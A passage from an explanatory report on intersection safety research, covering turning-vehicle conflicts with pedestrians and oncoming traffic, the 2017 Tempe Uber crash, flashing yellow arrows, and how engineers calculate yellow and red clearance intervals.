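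4. Accelerating fails if he reaches the middle between 0.03 and 1.03 seconds after the car detects him. Braking fails if he reaches it between 0.28 and 1.28 seconds. Both fail between 0.28 and 1.03 seconds.
5. At his walking speed, those times put him between 0.55 and 2.07 metres from the middle of the car's path when it detects him. From anywhere in that band, neither choice avoids a conflict.
6. Pedestrians arrive at random, on average one a minute. The chance that at least one of them falls in this 0.76-second window is 1 − e^(−0.76/60), or about 1.25 percent.

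The model has two other cases:

- A car turning left at the start of its green has a queue on its right that hides a late pedestrian until the car is 3 metres away. The band is 0.06 to 1.82 metres and the chance of a conflict is 1.45 percent. This can happen on a green arrow too, because the pedestrian is left over from the previous phase.
- A car going straight at 25 mph passes stopped vehicles at the start of green and detects the pedestrian at 4 metres. The band is 0 to 1.68 metres and the chance is 1.58 percent.

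### How far to trust the result

The 1.25 percent depends heavily on the inputs. Changing one at a time gives the following results.

| Change to the model | Chance of a conflict |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25% |
| The pedestrian walks at 1.2 m/s, not 2 m/s | 2.3% |
| The car takes 0.83 seconds to react | 1.7% |
| A 4-metre car is in the way until its rear has passed | 2.0% |
| Ten pedestrians arrive per minute, not one | 12% |
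| The car brakes at 8 m/s², not 4 m/s² | 0% |

Shetty and colleagues assumed that pedestrians move at two metres per second, which is close to a jog, because they had in mind people hurrying at the end of the pedestrian phase. Jagtap and Jermakian used speeds from 0.8 to 1.8 metres per second. Slower walkers are in more danger in Shetty and colleagues' model because they spend longer in front of the car.

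The reaction time matters more than the table suggests. The original model assumes the car responds the instant it detects the pedestrian, but elsewhere in the same paper, Shetty and colleagues give automated vehicles an average reaction time of 0.83 seconds. At 15 mph the car covers the 4 metres in 0.6 seconds, so it would be on the crosswalk before it responded.

Hard braking, by contrast, could prevent the conflict, but only if it began within 0.18 seconds, which no human driver can manage. A car on a dry road can often brake at about 8 metres per second squared, which would stop this one in 2.8 metres. Turning slowly is more dependable. With a quick human reaction of 0.7 seconds and the gentler braking, a driver could stop within 4 metres only from about 8 mph or less.

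The model also assumes that the pedestrian pays no attention and that nobody swerves. In the Utah videos, 87 percent of pedestrians showed no obvious reaction to the turning vehicle, and only five of 1,640 drivers swerved. Some people would jump back from a car 4 metres away, but the videos are weak evidence of how people react at that distance because most of the encounters called for no reaction.

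The conversion from conflicts to crashes is the least reliable step. Nobody had measured a conflict-to-collision ratio for pedestrians, so Shetty and colleagues used the highest ratio from a 1985 study of conflicts between vehicles. That gives about 2.8 crashes per million of these late discoveries. They expect the true rate to be considerably higher, partly because their conflicts already account for braking.

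The paper concludes that hidden pedestrians are "a major cause" of pedestrian crashes. Its calculation can't support that, because every percentage applies only to cases where a pedestrian is noticed too late for the car to stop. The model leaves out how often that happens at a real junction, which matters as much as everything it includes.

### What cameras recorded in Utah

Singleton and colleagues filmed right turns at 34 signalised intersections in 2021 and 2022. Students watched the recordings and logged 4,198 pedestrian crossings. The researchers analysed 1,640 "potential conflicts", meaning encounters in which a pedestrian and a right-turning vehicle passed the same point within ten seconds of each other. Most were too mild to count as conflicts in the usual sense. In 338 of them, about a fifth, the gap was three seconds or less.

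Gaps were shorter when the driver had a green light than when the light was red, and shorter on the second crosswalk than on the first. These two findings overlap because the WALK signal on the second crosswalk comes on during the driver's green. Drivers were more likely to stop on red, but overall 63 percent of drivers in these encounters never stopped.

People walking alone got shorter gaps than groups, and people leaving the kerb got shorter gaps than people arriving at it. Gaps also shrank when more vehicles were waiting to turn right. Singleton and colleagues suspect that drivers get impatient or that the vehicles in front block their view of the crosswalk. Drivers of trucks, buses and vehicles with trailers left longer gaps. The sharpness of the corner, the study's main focus, made no significant difference.

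A short gap is not always dangerous. In 61 percent of the encounters the pedestrian went first, and a driver who waits and then pulls away slowly behind the pedestrian can leave a gap of two seconds without frightening anyone. This may partly explain why another method produced a different result about red and green. Craig and Morris cite a 2017 analysis of recordings from inside ordinary people's cars, in which only half of right-turning drivers yielded to pedestrians and the risk was highest on red.

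### What cameras recorded in Minnesota

Craig and Morris studied whether right-turn lanes make crossing more dangerous for pedestrians. These lanes speed up traffic and reduce collisions between vehicles, but few researchers had looked at their effect on pedestrians. They filmed eight intersections in Saint Paul and coded 44,841 signal cycles, focusing on people who crossed on the WALK signal. They also stationed observers at the corners, filmed one intersection before and after it got right-turn lanes, and ran an experiment in a driving simulator.

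On roads with up to about 11,000 vehicles a day, drivers in a dedicated turn lane were more likely to stop for people on the second crosswalk than drivers in a lane shared with through traffic. They were less likely to stop on roads with 16,000 or more, although dedicated lanes there had fewer fast turns. With only eight intersections, other differences between the sites could explain part of the pattern.

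At the intersection filmed before and after the turn lanes were added, conflicts between turning drivers and pedestrians who had the WALK signal became less frequent. Craig and Morris think this is because drivers who no longer had to queue behind through traffic could turn on red, before pedestrians started to cross. But the same works also converted another lane for bicycles, and the comparison relies mainly on one week of footage from July 2025. Few people walked there, so a handful of encounters could change the result.

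The averages for all the filmed turns imply that drivers failed to yield in roughly one in five encounters on the second crosswalk. Part of the reason may be that many drivers weren't looking. The observers at the corners stood where a pedestrian would wait and noted whether each approaching driver looked at them or at anyone else at the crosswalk. Of the drivers whose eyes they could see, more than 60 percent did not visibly look. Some of those drivers may have noticed the observer without turning their heads. Still, the result fits the absence of any pillar effect in right turns, since a clear view doesn't help a driver who is looking elsewhere.

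### Giving pedestrians a head start

A leading pedestrian interval shows WALK a few seconds before parallel traffic gets a green light. With a five-second head start at 3.5 feet per second, a pedestrian is 17.5 feet from the kerb when the cars begin to move. A pedestrian who started from the corner that a right-turning driver is rounding has already crossed the lane she will turn into. One who started from the far side of a 60-foot street needs almost nine more seconds to reach that lane, but he is well out on the crosswalk, where she is more likely to notice him. Hu and Cicchino add that a head start can move people out from behind a car's pillars before the driver begins to turn.

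FHWA estimated in a 2018 evaluation that head starts reduced crashes between vehicles and pedestrians by 13 percent. A small effect makes sense, since a head start doesn't protect people who step off the kerb ten seconds into the green. Drivers can also turn during the head start where right turns on red are allowed. Singleton and colleagues recommend both head starts and bans on turning on red.

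Head starts are cheap. The controller only needs new timings, and the cost in time is a few seconds of green per phase.

### Separate phases and protected turns

A separate pedestrian phase stops every vehicle while people cross. This removes the conflict if everybody obeys the signals and drivers may not turn on red. On a 60-foot street, the phase takes 24 seconds (7 seconds of WALK and 17 to finish crossing), which is more than a quarter of a 90-second cycle. Pedestrians also lose time, because they can no longer walk while parallel traffic has green. Some will cross anyway, when drivers don't expect them. In the Utah encounters, 14 percent of pedestrians were crossing against a steady upraised hand, and gaps were shorter for them.

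Craig and Morris cite a model of 1,864 intersections in Montreal in which phases with all vehicles at red were associated with fewer pedestrian injuries. Green arrows that allow only straight-ahead traffic were associated with more injuries, even though they hold turning cars back. This is most likely because engineers install the arrows where turning cars are already a problem. The same bias could affect the result for all-red phases, but it would make them look less effective than they are.

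During a protected left turn, pedestrians wait to enter the crosswalk at the far end of the turn until the green arrow ends. The 2018 FHWA evaluation found no significant overall change in pedestrian crashes where cities had added protected left-turn phases, but signs of a benefit at crossings with 5,500 or more pedestrians a day. Some of those signals still allowed permissive turns for the rest of the green, so drivers could still turn across people on the crosswalk for part of every cycle.

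Signals that allow left turns only on an arrow should protect pedestrians better, but there is little evidence on how much. The Upper Great Plains Transportation Institute (2026) reports that University of Colorado Denver researchers found that cities use these signals inconsistently. The researchers could not fully measure the effect on safety because there are no comprehensive records of how existing signals control left turns.

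Shorter crossings may help with right turns too. In the Utah crash data, a crosswalk two lanes shorter was associated with 27 percent fewer right-turn pedestrian crashes, but only 9 to 10 percent fewer pedestrian crashes overall.

### Automatic braking in turns

Many new cars can detect a pedestrian and brake automatically. These systems reduce pedestrian crashes overall, but a 2022 study by Cicchino, cited in Hu and Cicchino, found no reduction in crashes where the vehicle was turning. On a straight road, the sensors can track a pedestrian ahead of the car for several seconds. In a turn, the pedestrian may enter their view from the side at the last moment, and the system has to predict a curved path to determine whether the pedestrian is in the way.

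American tests have mostly omitted turning cars. The IIHS *P-AEB Test Protocol* (2019) has an adult crossing at right angles to the car's path and a child emerging from behind an obstruction. AAA, the motoring organisation, tested four sedans from the 2024 and 2025 model years with an adult dummy crossing the road, by day and by night, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*. AAA's report describes the dummy as also crossing at 90 degrees to the car's path. The systems had improved since 2019 but remained unreliable in the dark. Good results in these tests are weak evidence of how well the systems work when a car is turning.

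AAA's newest test covers intersections, but with other vehicles as targets. In November 2026, Automotive Fleet reported that four 2026 models all avoided collisions in the standard scenarios, but three of them crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. This result doesn't carry over directly to pedestrians, who are smaller targets than cars but also slower. Euro NCAP, Europe's main crash-test programme, sets out paths for turning tests in its protocol *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2025), which also has a chapter on pedestrians and cyclists.

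Better software could close some of this gap, but a car's own sensors can't detect a pedestrian behind a line of oncoming trucks. For that case, Shetty and colleagues propose a sensor that monitors the crosswalk and sends what it detects to the turning car. This is similar to the pedestrian-in-crosswalk warnings that connected-vehicle projects have tried.

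## Turning left across oncoming traffic

In a permissive left turn, oncoming traffic also has a green light, so the driver has to find a gap and judge whether it is long enough. A line of oncoming trucks can hide a car as well as a pedestrian. In a protected left turn, the signal stops oncoming traffic, so the driver depends far less on what they can see.

Shetty and colleagues put crashes involving a left turn across oncoming traffic at 5.8 percent of all US crashes, based on data from 2011 to 2015. If that share still holds, about 356,000 of the 6.14 million police-reported crashes that NHTSA counted for 2023 were of this type, though not all of them happened at signals.

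TxDOT's *Crash Contributing Factors 2024* lists 7,243 crashes in rural Texas in 2024 in which a driver failed to yield while turning left, 47 of them fatal. Failure to yield on a right or left turn on red contributed to 620 crashes, none of them fatal. The left-turn count also includes crashes at driveways and junctions without signals, so the difference at signalised intersections is probably smaller.

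Motorcyclists are especially at risk from vehicles turning left. *Left-turn crashes and motorcycle safety* (Teoh, 2023) found that the most common type of fatal two-vehicle motorcycle crash from 2017 to 2021 was another vehicle turning left across the motorcycle's path, accounting for 26 percent of them. UPS plans its delivery routes to avoid left turns.

### How long a gap drivers want

Khattak, Dzawu and Zhao (2026), in *Guidance for Left-Turn Flashing Yellow Arrow (FYA) Implementation in Nebraska*, used traffic cameras at 43 intersections in Lincoln to record 948 decisions to take or refuse a gap in oncoming traffic. From these they estimated the critical gap, roughly the length at which a typical driver switches from waiting to going. The critical gap was 4.28 seconds where the protected arrow came before the oncoming green (a leading arrow) and 3.85 seconds where it came afterwards (a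 lagging arrow).

An oncoming car covers 45 metres in four seconds at 25 mph, and 72 metres at 40 mph. A driver who wants a four-second gap therefore has to see at least that far up the oncoming lane.

Drivers waiting to turn left often cannot see the oncoming traffic they have to cross. At many junctions the left-turn lanes face each other, so a northbound driver waiting to turn left faces a queue of southbound drivers waiting to do the same. That queue hides cars in the southbound through lane beyond it until they are almost at the intersection. Those cars have a green light and may be moving at full speed.

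A roof-mounted sensor helps only if the vehicles in the queue are low enough to see over. Shetty and colleagues consider a sedan 56 inches tall with a laser scanner a foot above its roof. The scanner can't see over anything taller than 68 inches, and the average light pickup is 76 inches tall.

### Why 17 mph is the limit

In Shetty and colleagues' example, the turning car and a car in the hidden lane first see each other when the oncoming car is 12 metres from the conflict zone. The oncoming driver takes 0.7 seconds to react, which is quick, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. She can stop in time only if her speed *v*, in metres per second, satisfies

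*v*² ≤ 2 × 4 × (12 − 0.7*v*).

A driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop within 12 metres from a speed of at most 7.4 metres per second, or about 17 mph. With a more typical reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the limit falls to 12 mph. Doubling the braking to 8 metres per second squared, with the 0.7-second reaction, raises the limit only to 21 mph. To stop within 12 metres from 25 mph, even a driver who reacted in 0.7 seconds would have to brake at 15 metres per second squared.

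The timing is flawed because a car at 25 mph that is just out of sight when the turn begins reaches the conflict zone in 1.1 seconds, and has probably passed before the turning car arrives. The danger comes from a car further back, which appears partway through the turn. The limit applies to that car too, because in the geometry that Shetty and colleagues give in an appendix, the distance at which the two cars first come into view of each other stays between 10 and 12 metres until the turning car is more than 5 metres into its curve.

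According to the same appendix, a car turning at 10 mph can neither stop before the conflict zone nor accelerate out of the way in time if it is between about 4.3 and 7.3 metres into the curve when it first detects the other car. Outside that stretch, it can avoid the crash by braking or accelerating. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation Study Shows that 18 to 84 Percent of Left Turns Across* (2020) reports that, in simulation, automatic braking could prevent 18 to 84 percent of these crashes, and warnings alone 0 to 32 percent.

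### Watching an empty lane for 443 seconds

Since no blind turn is completely safe at normal speeds, Shetty and colleagues ask how an automated vehicle could keep the risk to a level that people already accept. Their benchmark is Market and Octavia, the San Francisco intersection with the most crashes of this type, which had ten between 2011 and 2017. Assuming 100 left turns an hour there during four peak hours each weekday, they estimate one crash per 71,000 turns. At 1,490 conflicts per crash, a 2.1 percent chance of a conflict per turn would match that crash rate.

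An oncoming car at 25 mph needs 23.45 metres to stop but has only 12. At that speed it covers the 11.45-metre shortfall in 1.02 seconds, so a blind turn leads to a conflict if a car arrives within a particular 1.02-second window. If cars arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, the chance of that is 1 − e^(−1.02λ). That chance is below 2.1 percent only if λ is below about 0.0208, or one car every 48 seconds (75 an hour).

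The vehicle doesn't know λ, so it waits and watches for cars coming out from behind the queue. If traffic were exactly at the limit, the chance of seeing none for *t* seconds would be e^(−0.0208*t*). Shetty and colleagues let the vehicle turn only once this chance has fallen to 0.0001:

*t* = ln(10,000) ÷ 0.0208 = 443 seconds.

The vehicle would have to observe an empty lane for more than seven minutes before turning. Even with traffic at half the limit, it would observe seven empty minutes only about one time in a hundred, so it would hardly ever turn.

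### Which parts of the result hold up

The 0.0001 threshold is much stricter than the risk warrants. A vehicle that misjudges the traffic makes a turn with a somewhat more than 2.1 percent chance of a conflict, and very few conflicts end in a crash. With the 0.05 that statisticians commonly use, the wait falls from 443 seconds to about 144. Shetty and colleagues calculate that, with the 0.0001 threshold, the wait falls to about 170 seconds if the turning car may brake or accelerate to avoid danger. Both changes together reduce it to 55 seconds.

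The calculation also assumes that the vehicle starts out knowing nothing about traffic in the hidden lane. An automated vehicle could carry records of how busy each lane is at each hour, and watching would then add little. If the hidden lane normally carries fewer than 75 cars an hour, the vehicle can turn at once. If it carries more, as it usually will at a junction busy enough to have a standing queue of left-turners, waiting for a quiet spell doesn't make the next blind turn acceptable. The model assumes that cars arrive at random, so an empty minute doesn't make a car any less likely in the next second.

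The view would not stay blocked for 443 seconds either, because that is several signal cycles and the opposing queue will often clear during each one.

Most drivers would solve the problem by edging forward. Shetty and colleagues rule this out because, they say, most traffic laws forbid drivers to enter an intersection unless they are sure of clearing it. Many drivers do it anyway, and it works in the paper's own geometry. A driver who has crept 7.7 metres along the curve can see the 23.45 metres that an oncoming car at 25 mph needs to stop, and is still 2 or 3 metres short of the oncoming car's lane.

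The San Francisco benchmark also suggests that drivers rarely turn left without looking. If the hidden lane there carried 300 cars an hour (an invented figure) and every left-turning driver went without looking, the model would predict five or six crashes a year, but the intersection had fewer than 1.5 a year.

However, some of the assumptions make the wait too short. The ratio of 1,490 conflicts per crash comes from conflicts in which the drivers had not yet braked. The model counts only conflicts that braking can't prevent, so a larger share of them should end in crashes. If the right ratio were 149, the wait would be over an hour.

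The figure of 443 seconds is therefore too unreliable to quote as a property of automated vehicles. The 17 mph limit is much more reliable because it depends on little more than sight distance and braking. At ordinary speeds, an oncoming driver can't brake in time to avoid someone who turns without a clear view, so the turning driver has to get a better view, wait for a green arrow or learn from another source that the lane is empty.

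### Two drivers turning into the same road

A northbound driver turning left and a southbound driver turning right both head west. If there is only one westbound lane, they both turn into it. Grembek and colleagues list this among six conflicts because the left-turning driver may not detect the other car. That car comes from the far side of the oncoming traffic, and she may assume it is going straight.

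Who must yield depends on the signal phase. When both directions have an ordinary green, a driver turning left must yield to oncoming traffic, including cars turning right. When the left-turning driver has a green arrow, oncoming drivers face a red light. They may still turn right after stopping, but they must yield to the left-turning driver.

The right of way can pass from a left-turning driver to an oncoming right-turning driver within half a minute, and neither can see the other's light. If the left-turning driver remembers having the arrow and the right-turning driver has just got a green, each may expect the westbound lane to be free. A second westbound lane removes the conflict only if each driver turns into the lane nearer to them.

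### The Tempe crash of March 2017

On the evening of 24 March 2017, a Honda and a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing collided in Tempe, Arizona. Grembek and colleagues reconstruct the crash from press reports and the police diagram. The Honda was northbound on McClintock Drive and entered the intersection on green to turn left across three southbound lanes. It stopped, then moved slowly across the first two lanes, in front of traffic that had backed up and stopped. The Volvo was travelling in the third lane at 38 mph, in a 40 mph zone, and entered the intersection as the light turned yellow.

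After the impact, the Volvo hit a signal pole, rolled onto its side and struck two of the stopped cars. Nobody was seriously hurt. According to the Associated Press' *Self-driving uber SUV struck during Arizona accident* (2017), police cited the Honda's driver for failing to yield and said the Volvo had obeyed the law.

After a Honda and a self-driving Uber Volvo collided at an Arizona intersection, the Honda's driver told police that as far as she could tell the third lane was empty, and that she then "saw a car flying through the intersection", according to Business Insider's *The self-driving Uber in the Arizona crash was hit crossing an intersection*. One witness blamed the Volvo for speeding up to beat the light, but other witnesses did not blame it. An Uber employee in the Volvo gave its speed as 38 mph and said traffic had created a blind spot, according to Insurance Journal's *Police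 Report on Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Tells Complex Tale* (2017).

Grembek and colleagues identify four errors that may have contributed, and a message that could have prevented each.

| Possible error | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The Volvo may not have known that oncoming traffic was allowed to turn left | A SPaT message giving the lights for every approach |
| The Volvo did not predict the yellow | The same message, which estimates when the light will change |
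| The Volvo did not allow for the stopped cars, which hid the Honda until the Volvo was 10 feet from the stop line | A calculation of its blind zone, with a collision-avoidance message from the intersection |
| The Honda's driver saw a short stretch of empty lane and concluded that nobody was coming | A collision-avoidance message, or a warning sign at the roadside |

The first message would have added little, since oncoming drivers can nearly always turn left on an ordinary green. A forecast of the yellow would have helped only by making the Volvo slow down, which the two lanes of stopped cars already gave it reason to do. Grembek and colleagues calculate that the Volvo needed 49 feet to stop from 38 mph, even with extremely hard braking and no reaction time. To stop within 10 feet, it could have been going no faster than 17 mph, or about 7 mph with the 0.83-second reaction time that Shetty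 and colleagues give for automated vehicles. The collision happened slightly beyond the stop line, which allows a little more room, but not nearly enough to stop from 38 mph.

A message to the Honda looks more useful. Grembek and colleagues propose a detector in the third lane, 200 feet before the stop line. At 38 mph, the Volvo would have passed it about 3.6 seconds before reaching the line, and they assume the Honda could stop in three seconds. That leaves roughly half a second for the system to detect the Volvo and alert the Honda's driver. The Honda, an ordinary car driven by a person, would also have needed a radio to receive the message.

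Uber took its test cars off the road over the weekend and returned them early the next week. The crash is sometimes confused with a more serious one in the same city a year later, when another Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the later crash. Neither crash is good evidence about the automated vehicles on the road today.

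### Flashing yellow arrows

Some drivers think a round green light gives them the right of way when turning left. For permissive left turns, American highway agencies have increasingly replaced it with a flashing yellow arrow, which means drivers may turn after yielding. The arrow has its own signal head, so engineers can also switch a turn between protected and permissive at different times of day.

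The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Flashing Yellow Arrows at Signalized Intersections* (2020) covers 307 intersections with the arrow and 438 without it in Nevada, North Carolina, Oklahoma and Oregon. It compares crashes after installation with the number expected without the arrow, based on each site's own history and on similar untreated sites. This matters because agencies often treat an intersection after an unusually bad spell, when crashes would have fallen anyway.

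The table gives the change in crashes between left-turning and oncoming vehicles at four-leg intersections. Nevada had no separate counts of these crashes, so some rows are based on fewer sites than the table lists.

| Left turns before the change | Left turns after the change | Sites | Change in crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Permissive, with flashing arrow | 12 | −45% |
| Permissive, or protected for part of the cycle | Permissive, with flashing arrow | 25 | −27% |
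| Protected for part of the cycle | The same, with flashing arrow on one road | 136 | −38% |
| Protected for part of the cycle | The same, with flashing arrow on both roads | 64 | −49% |
| Fully protected on at least one approach | Protected for part of the cycle, with flashing arrow | 18 | +91% |
| Fully protected on at least one approach | The same, varying by time of day | 12 | +15% (not significant) |

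The flashing arrow reduced left-turn crashes where drivers could already turn permissively, but these crashes rose 91 percent where it replaced full protection. Agencies usually replace full protection to give through traffic more green time. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because it comes from only 18 sites, which had 71 crashes against an expected 37. Injury crashes of all kinds barely changed at those sites, with 120 against an expected 118. Still, the increase is good evidence that protected phases prevent left-turn crashes. At $6,000 per approach, the flashing arrow is a cheap improvement where the turn is already permissive.

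Results from Nebraska are less favourable. Khattak and colleagues analysed 3,945 left-turn crashes at 324 intersections in Lincoln and Omaha between 2015 and 2024 and found no significant change after the arrows were installed. When they left out five busy intersections where crashes had risen most, crashes at lagging arrows were 15 percent lower. But dropping the worst sites after seeing the results will almost always improve the average. Their model also doesn't account for the kind of signal the arrow replaced, and the results of the four-state study depended on that. They cite a Missouri evaluation of 841 signals that found crashes fell by 14 to 18 percent.

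Engineers also adopted the flashing yellow arrow to eliminate a hazard called the yellow trap, which can occur where one direction has a leading left-turn arrow and the other a lagging one. A northbound driver is waiting inside the junction to turn left on a round green. When her light turns yellow, she assumes that oncoming traffic also has yellow and is about to stop. But southbound traffic still has green because its own left-turn arrow is about to start, so she turns in front of a driver who has no reason to slow down. A flashing yellow arrow can keep flashing for as long as oncoming traffic has green, so she knows that she must still yield.

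Some drivers in Omaha appear to have fallen into the trap anyway. On 1 August 2022, a camera filmed a westbound driver waiting at a flashing yellow arrow for oncoming vehicles to pass. The signal for westbound through traffic, next to her arrow, changed from yellow to red. She let two more vehicles pass, then turned and collided with the next ones. Her arrow was still flashing, and the oncoming vehicles still had a green light. Khattak and colleagues call this a "perceived yellow trap", in which the driver responds to the signal next to her own.

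The same pattern appeared in 13 of 18 filmed crashes, or 72 percent. City engineers had picked those 18 from 32 left-turn crashes at the three intersections because the arrow might have played a part, so the pattern's share of all left-turn crashes there could be as low as 41 percent. Khattak and colleagues recommend lagging arrows at busy junctions, so that a driver still waiting when the permissive period ends gets a protected turn.

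## Stopping or going when the light turns yellow

The Omaha drivers who turned too soon had reacted to the wrong signal. A driver going straight has only one signal to follow, but when it turns yellow, she must decide almost at once whether to stop or keep going. If she brakes hard, the driver behind may hit her, but if she enters the intersection too late, she may still be in it when cross traffic gets a green light.

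### Three zones on the approach

In 1960, General Motors researchers Denos Gazis, Robert Herman and Alexei Maradudin published an analysis of the yellow light, which they called the amber signal light. Their abstract, quoted in Improbable Research's *The Dilemma-Zone Calculation*, describes a driver who is too close to the intersection to stop safely or comfortably when the light turns yellow, but too far away to clear it before the red. They called the stretch of road where this happens a dilemma zone, and traced it to badly timed signals.

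*Dilemma Zone Protection and Signal Coordination at Closely-Spaced High-Speed Intersections*, a 2001 report by Pant and Cheng for Ohio's transportation department, compares two distances to determine whether a dilemma zone exists. The stopping distance is the shortest distance in which a driver can react and brake comfortably to a stop. The clearing distance is the farthest she can be from the intersection and still get through in time. If the stopping distance is longer, the road between the two distances is a dilemma zone, where she can neither stop comfortably nor get through in time. If the clearing distance is longer, the road between them is an option zone, where she can safely do either.

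The indecision zone is defined by how drivers respond to a yellow light rather than by what they are able to do. Engineers commonly mark it from the point where 10 percent of drivers stop to the point where 90 percent do. At 45 mph, according to Pant and Cheng, it runs from 152 to 327 feet before the intersection, and a car crosses it in 2.7 seconds. A longer yellow can remove a dilemma zone, but some drivers will still stop where others would go.

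Engineers often call both of these "the dilemma zone". *VISTA-DZ* (2026), a paper on predicting individual drivers' choices, notes that both definitions are still in use after more than six decades of research. Pant and Cheng define the zone by the two distances but give the 10 and 90 percent points as its boundaries.

### When a driver may enter

State law determines what drivers must do before the light turns red. *Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Interval Pooled Fund Study* (Cesme, Stevanovic and colleagues, 2023), a research review for FHWA, reports that 39 states have a permissive yellow law, which lets drivers enter at any time during the yellow and still be in the intersection when the light turns red. Ten states let drivers enter on yellow only if they can't stop safely, though they may then finish crossing on red. In West Virginia, they must also be able to clear the intersection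 before the light turns red.

The 1960 definition best fits West Virginia's law, which requires a driver to clear the intersection before the red. A permissive law requires the driver only to enter it by then. The difference is large on a wide street. A 20-foot car crossing an 80-foot street must travel 100 feet past the stop line to clear it. At 45 mph the car covers 284 feet in a 4.3-second yellow, so a driver who is 250 feet from the stop line when the yellow begins can enter lawfully in most states but can't clear the intersection before the red.

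Drivers may not know which rule applies to them. *Determining Yellow Change and Clearance Intervals for Left-Turning Phases* (Jerome, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that found 74 percent of states had a permissive law, but 72 percent taught the restrictive rule in their driver manuals.

### Calculating the yellow

The yellow has to be long enough for a driver who is just too close to stop. Suppose she is travelling at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a steady rate *a*. Her stopping distance is

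*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*.

If she keeps going instead, she covers that distance in *d* ÷ *v* seconds, so the yellow must last at least

*Y* = *t* + *v* ÷ 2*a*.

On a hill, gravity adds to the braking or takes away from it. If *G* is the gradient as a fraction, negative when the road runs downhill, the formula in feet and seconds becomes

*Y* = *t* + *v* ÷ (2*a* + 64.4*G*).

Engineers usually assume a reaction time of one second and braking at 10 feet per second squared. At 45 mph, or 66 feet per second, a driver travels 66 feet while reacting and 218 feet while braking, a total of 284 feet. The yellow lasts 1 + 66 ÷ (2 × 10) = 4.3 seconds on a level road and 4.9 seconds on a 5 percent downhill slope.

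If the yellow lasts only 3.5 seconds, the same driver covers 231 feet before the red. Anyone between 231 and 284 feet from the line when the yellow starts can neither stop comfortably nor enter legally. This 53-foot stretch is the dilemma zone. Speeding up doesn't solve the problem, because a driver at the far end of the zone with a one-second reaction time would have to accelerate to about 74 mph to enter before the red.

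*An Update on Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Intervals* (2023), a presentation by the Institute of Transportation Engineers, explains that the yellow is the time a driver who keeps going needs to cover the braking distance, not the time needed to stop. A driver who brakes from 284 feet away comes to rest 7.6 seconds after the yellow begins, more than three seconds into the red, which is how the formula should work.

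### Faster drivers and quicker reactions

The same yellow duration can suit one driver but not another. The table gives the zone each vehicle would face on a level road.

| Approaching vehicle | Stopping distance | With a 3.5 s yellow | With a 4.3 s yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph, reacts in 1 s | 284 ft | Dilemma zone, 53 ft | Neither |
| 55 mph, reacts in 1 s | 406 ft | Dilemma zone, 124 ft | Dilemma zone, 59 ft |
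| 30 mph, reacts in 1 s | 141 ft | Option zone, 13 ft | Option zone, 48 ft |
| 45 mph, automated, reacts in 0.3 s | 238 ft | Dilemma zone, 7 ft | Option zone, 46 ft |

A speeding driver has a dilemma zone even at a signal timed correctly for 45 mph. ITE therefore recommends timing the yellow for the 85th-percentile speed, which only 15 percent of drivers exceed. Where nobody has measured speeds, it suggests adding 7 mph to the limit for traffic going straight, which gives a yellow of 4.8 seconds on a 45 mph road. But most agencies in a small survey by Cesme and colleagues used the posted limit, which on the same road leaves a driver going 52 mph with a 39-foot dilemma zone.

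The automated vehicle's advantage depends almost entirely on its reaction time. The 0.3 seconds in the table is an assumption. With Shetty and colleagues' average of 0.83 seconds, the dilemma zone under the short yellow would be 42 feet, not much shorter than a human driver's.

Drivers' reaction times also vary. *Guidelines for Timing Yellow and Red Intervals at Signalized Intersections* (McGee, Moriarty and colleagues, 2011) reports field measurements in which drivers took 1.0 second on average to start braking, but 15 percent took longer than about 1.33 seconds. A driver who takes 1.33 seconds needs 306 feet to stop from 45 mph. With a 4.3-second yellow, she has a 22-foot dilemma zone even without speeding, unless she brakes a little harder than the formula assumes.

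### Clearing the intersection

Under a permissive law, a driver can enter at the last instant of yellow, so she needs a little more time to get across. The red clearance interval provides it:

*R* = (*W* + *L*) ÷ *v* − *s*.

*W* is the distance across the intersection, *L* is the length of the vehicle, and *s* is the time waiting cross traffic takes to start moving. At 45 mph, or 66 feet per second, the 20-foot car takes (80 + 20) ÷ 66, or 1.5 seconds, to clear an 80-foot street. Subtracting one second for the start-up delay leaves half a second.

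McGee and colleagues recommend that one-second subtraction. They found that the first waiting driver takes an average of 1.1 seconds to start, but a driver who rolls up to the line just as her light turns green has no delay. She is also the most likely to meet a late car, so the subtraction removes a second that could help her avoid it.

Slow vehicles need more clearance time, even though they need less yellow. By Pant and Cheng's figures, a car crossing a 110-foot street needs 6.9 seconds of combined yellow and red clearance at 20 mph and 6.3 seconds at 45 mph, before any deduction for start-up delay.

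Some agencies outside the United States calculate the interval separately for each pair of movements. They compare the time a late vehicle needs to leave the conflict zone with the time the next vehicle needs to reach it. In an example from Cesme and colleagues, this method gave an interval of between zero and about one second, compared with two seconds under the American formula. American controllers can't easily use this method because they set the interval by the phase that is ending, regardless of which phase comes next.

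The crash evidence for red clearance is mixed. Cesme and colleagues cite a study in which crashes fell 20 percent at 14 intersections where agencies had lengthened the red clearance interval by an average of 1.1 seconds. In another study, of 30 mph streets in Minneapolis, the relevant types of crash rose about 30 percent at 22 intersections that gained a red clearance interval. Engineers may have added the interval where crashes were already becoming more common, which would make it look harmful.

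In an analysis of red-light camera photographs, most of the 22 crashes with opposing left-turning vehicles happened in the first few seconds of red, while all but one of the 41 right-angle crashes happened more than five seconds into it. Half a second of red clearance helps when a driver misjudges the yellow, but not when a driver enters five seconds into the red.

### What drivers do at yellow

The formula gives faster roads a longer yellow, but drivers don't seem to adjust to speed that way. Cesme and colleagues describe a study of seven intersections in Virginia and Texas, where 95 percent of the drivers who kept going reached the line within about 4.5 seconds, whatever their speed. An Arizona study found that about 95 percent of the last cars through were within four seconds of the intersection when the yellow began. At 30 mph the formula gives only 3.2 seconds, so some drivers who think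 they have time will enter on red.

These findings are compatible with the formula, which determines whether a driver has a comfortable choice, not which choice the driver makes. A driver on a 30 mph street who is 3.8 seconds away can stop easily, but the field studies suggest that many such drivers keep going. A uniform yellow of four to five seconds would accommodate them but would take some time from the green.

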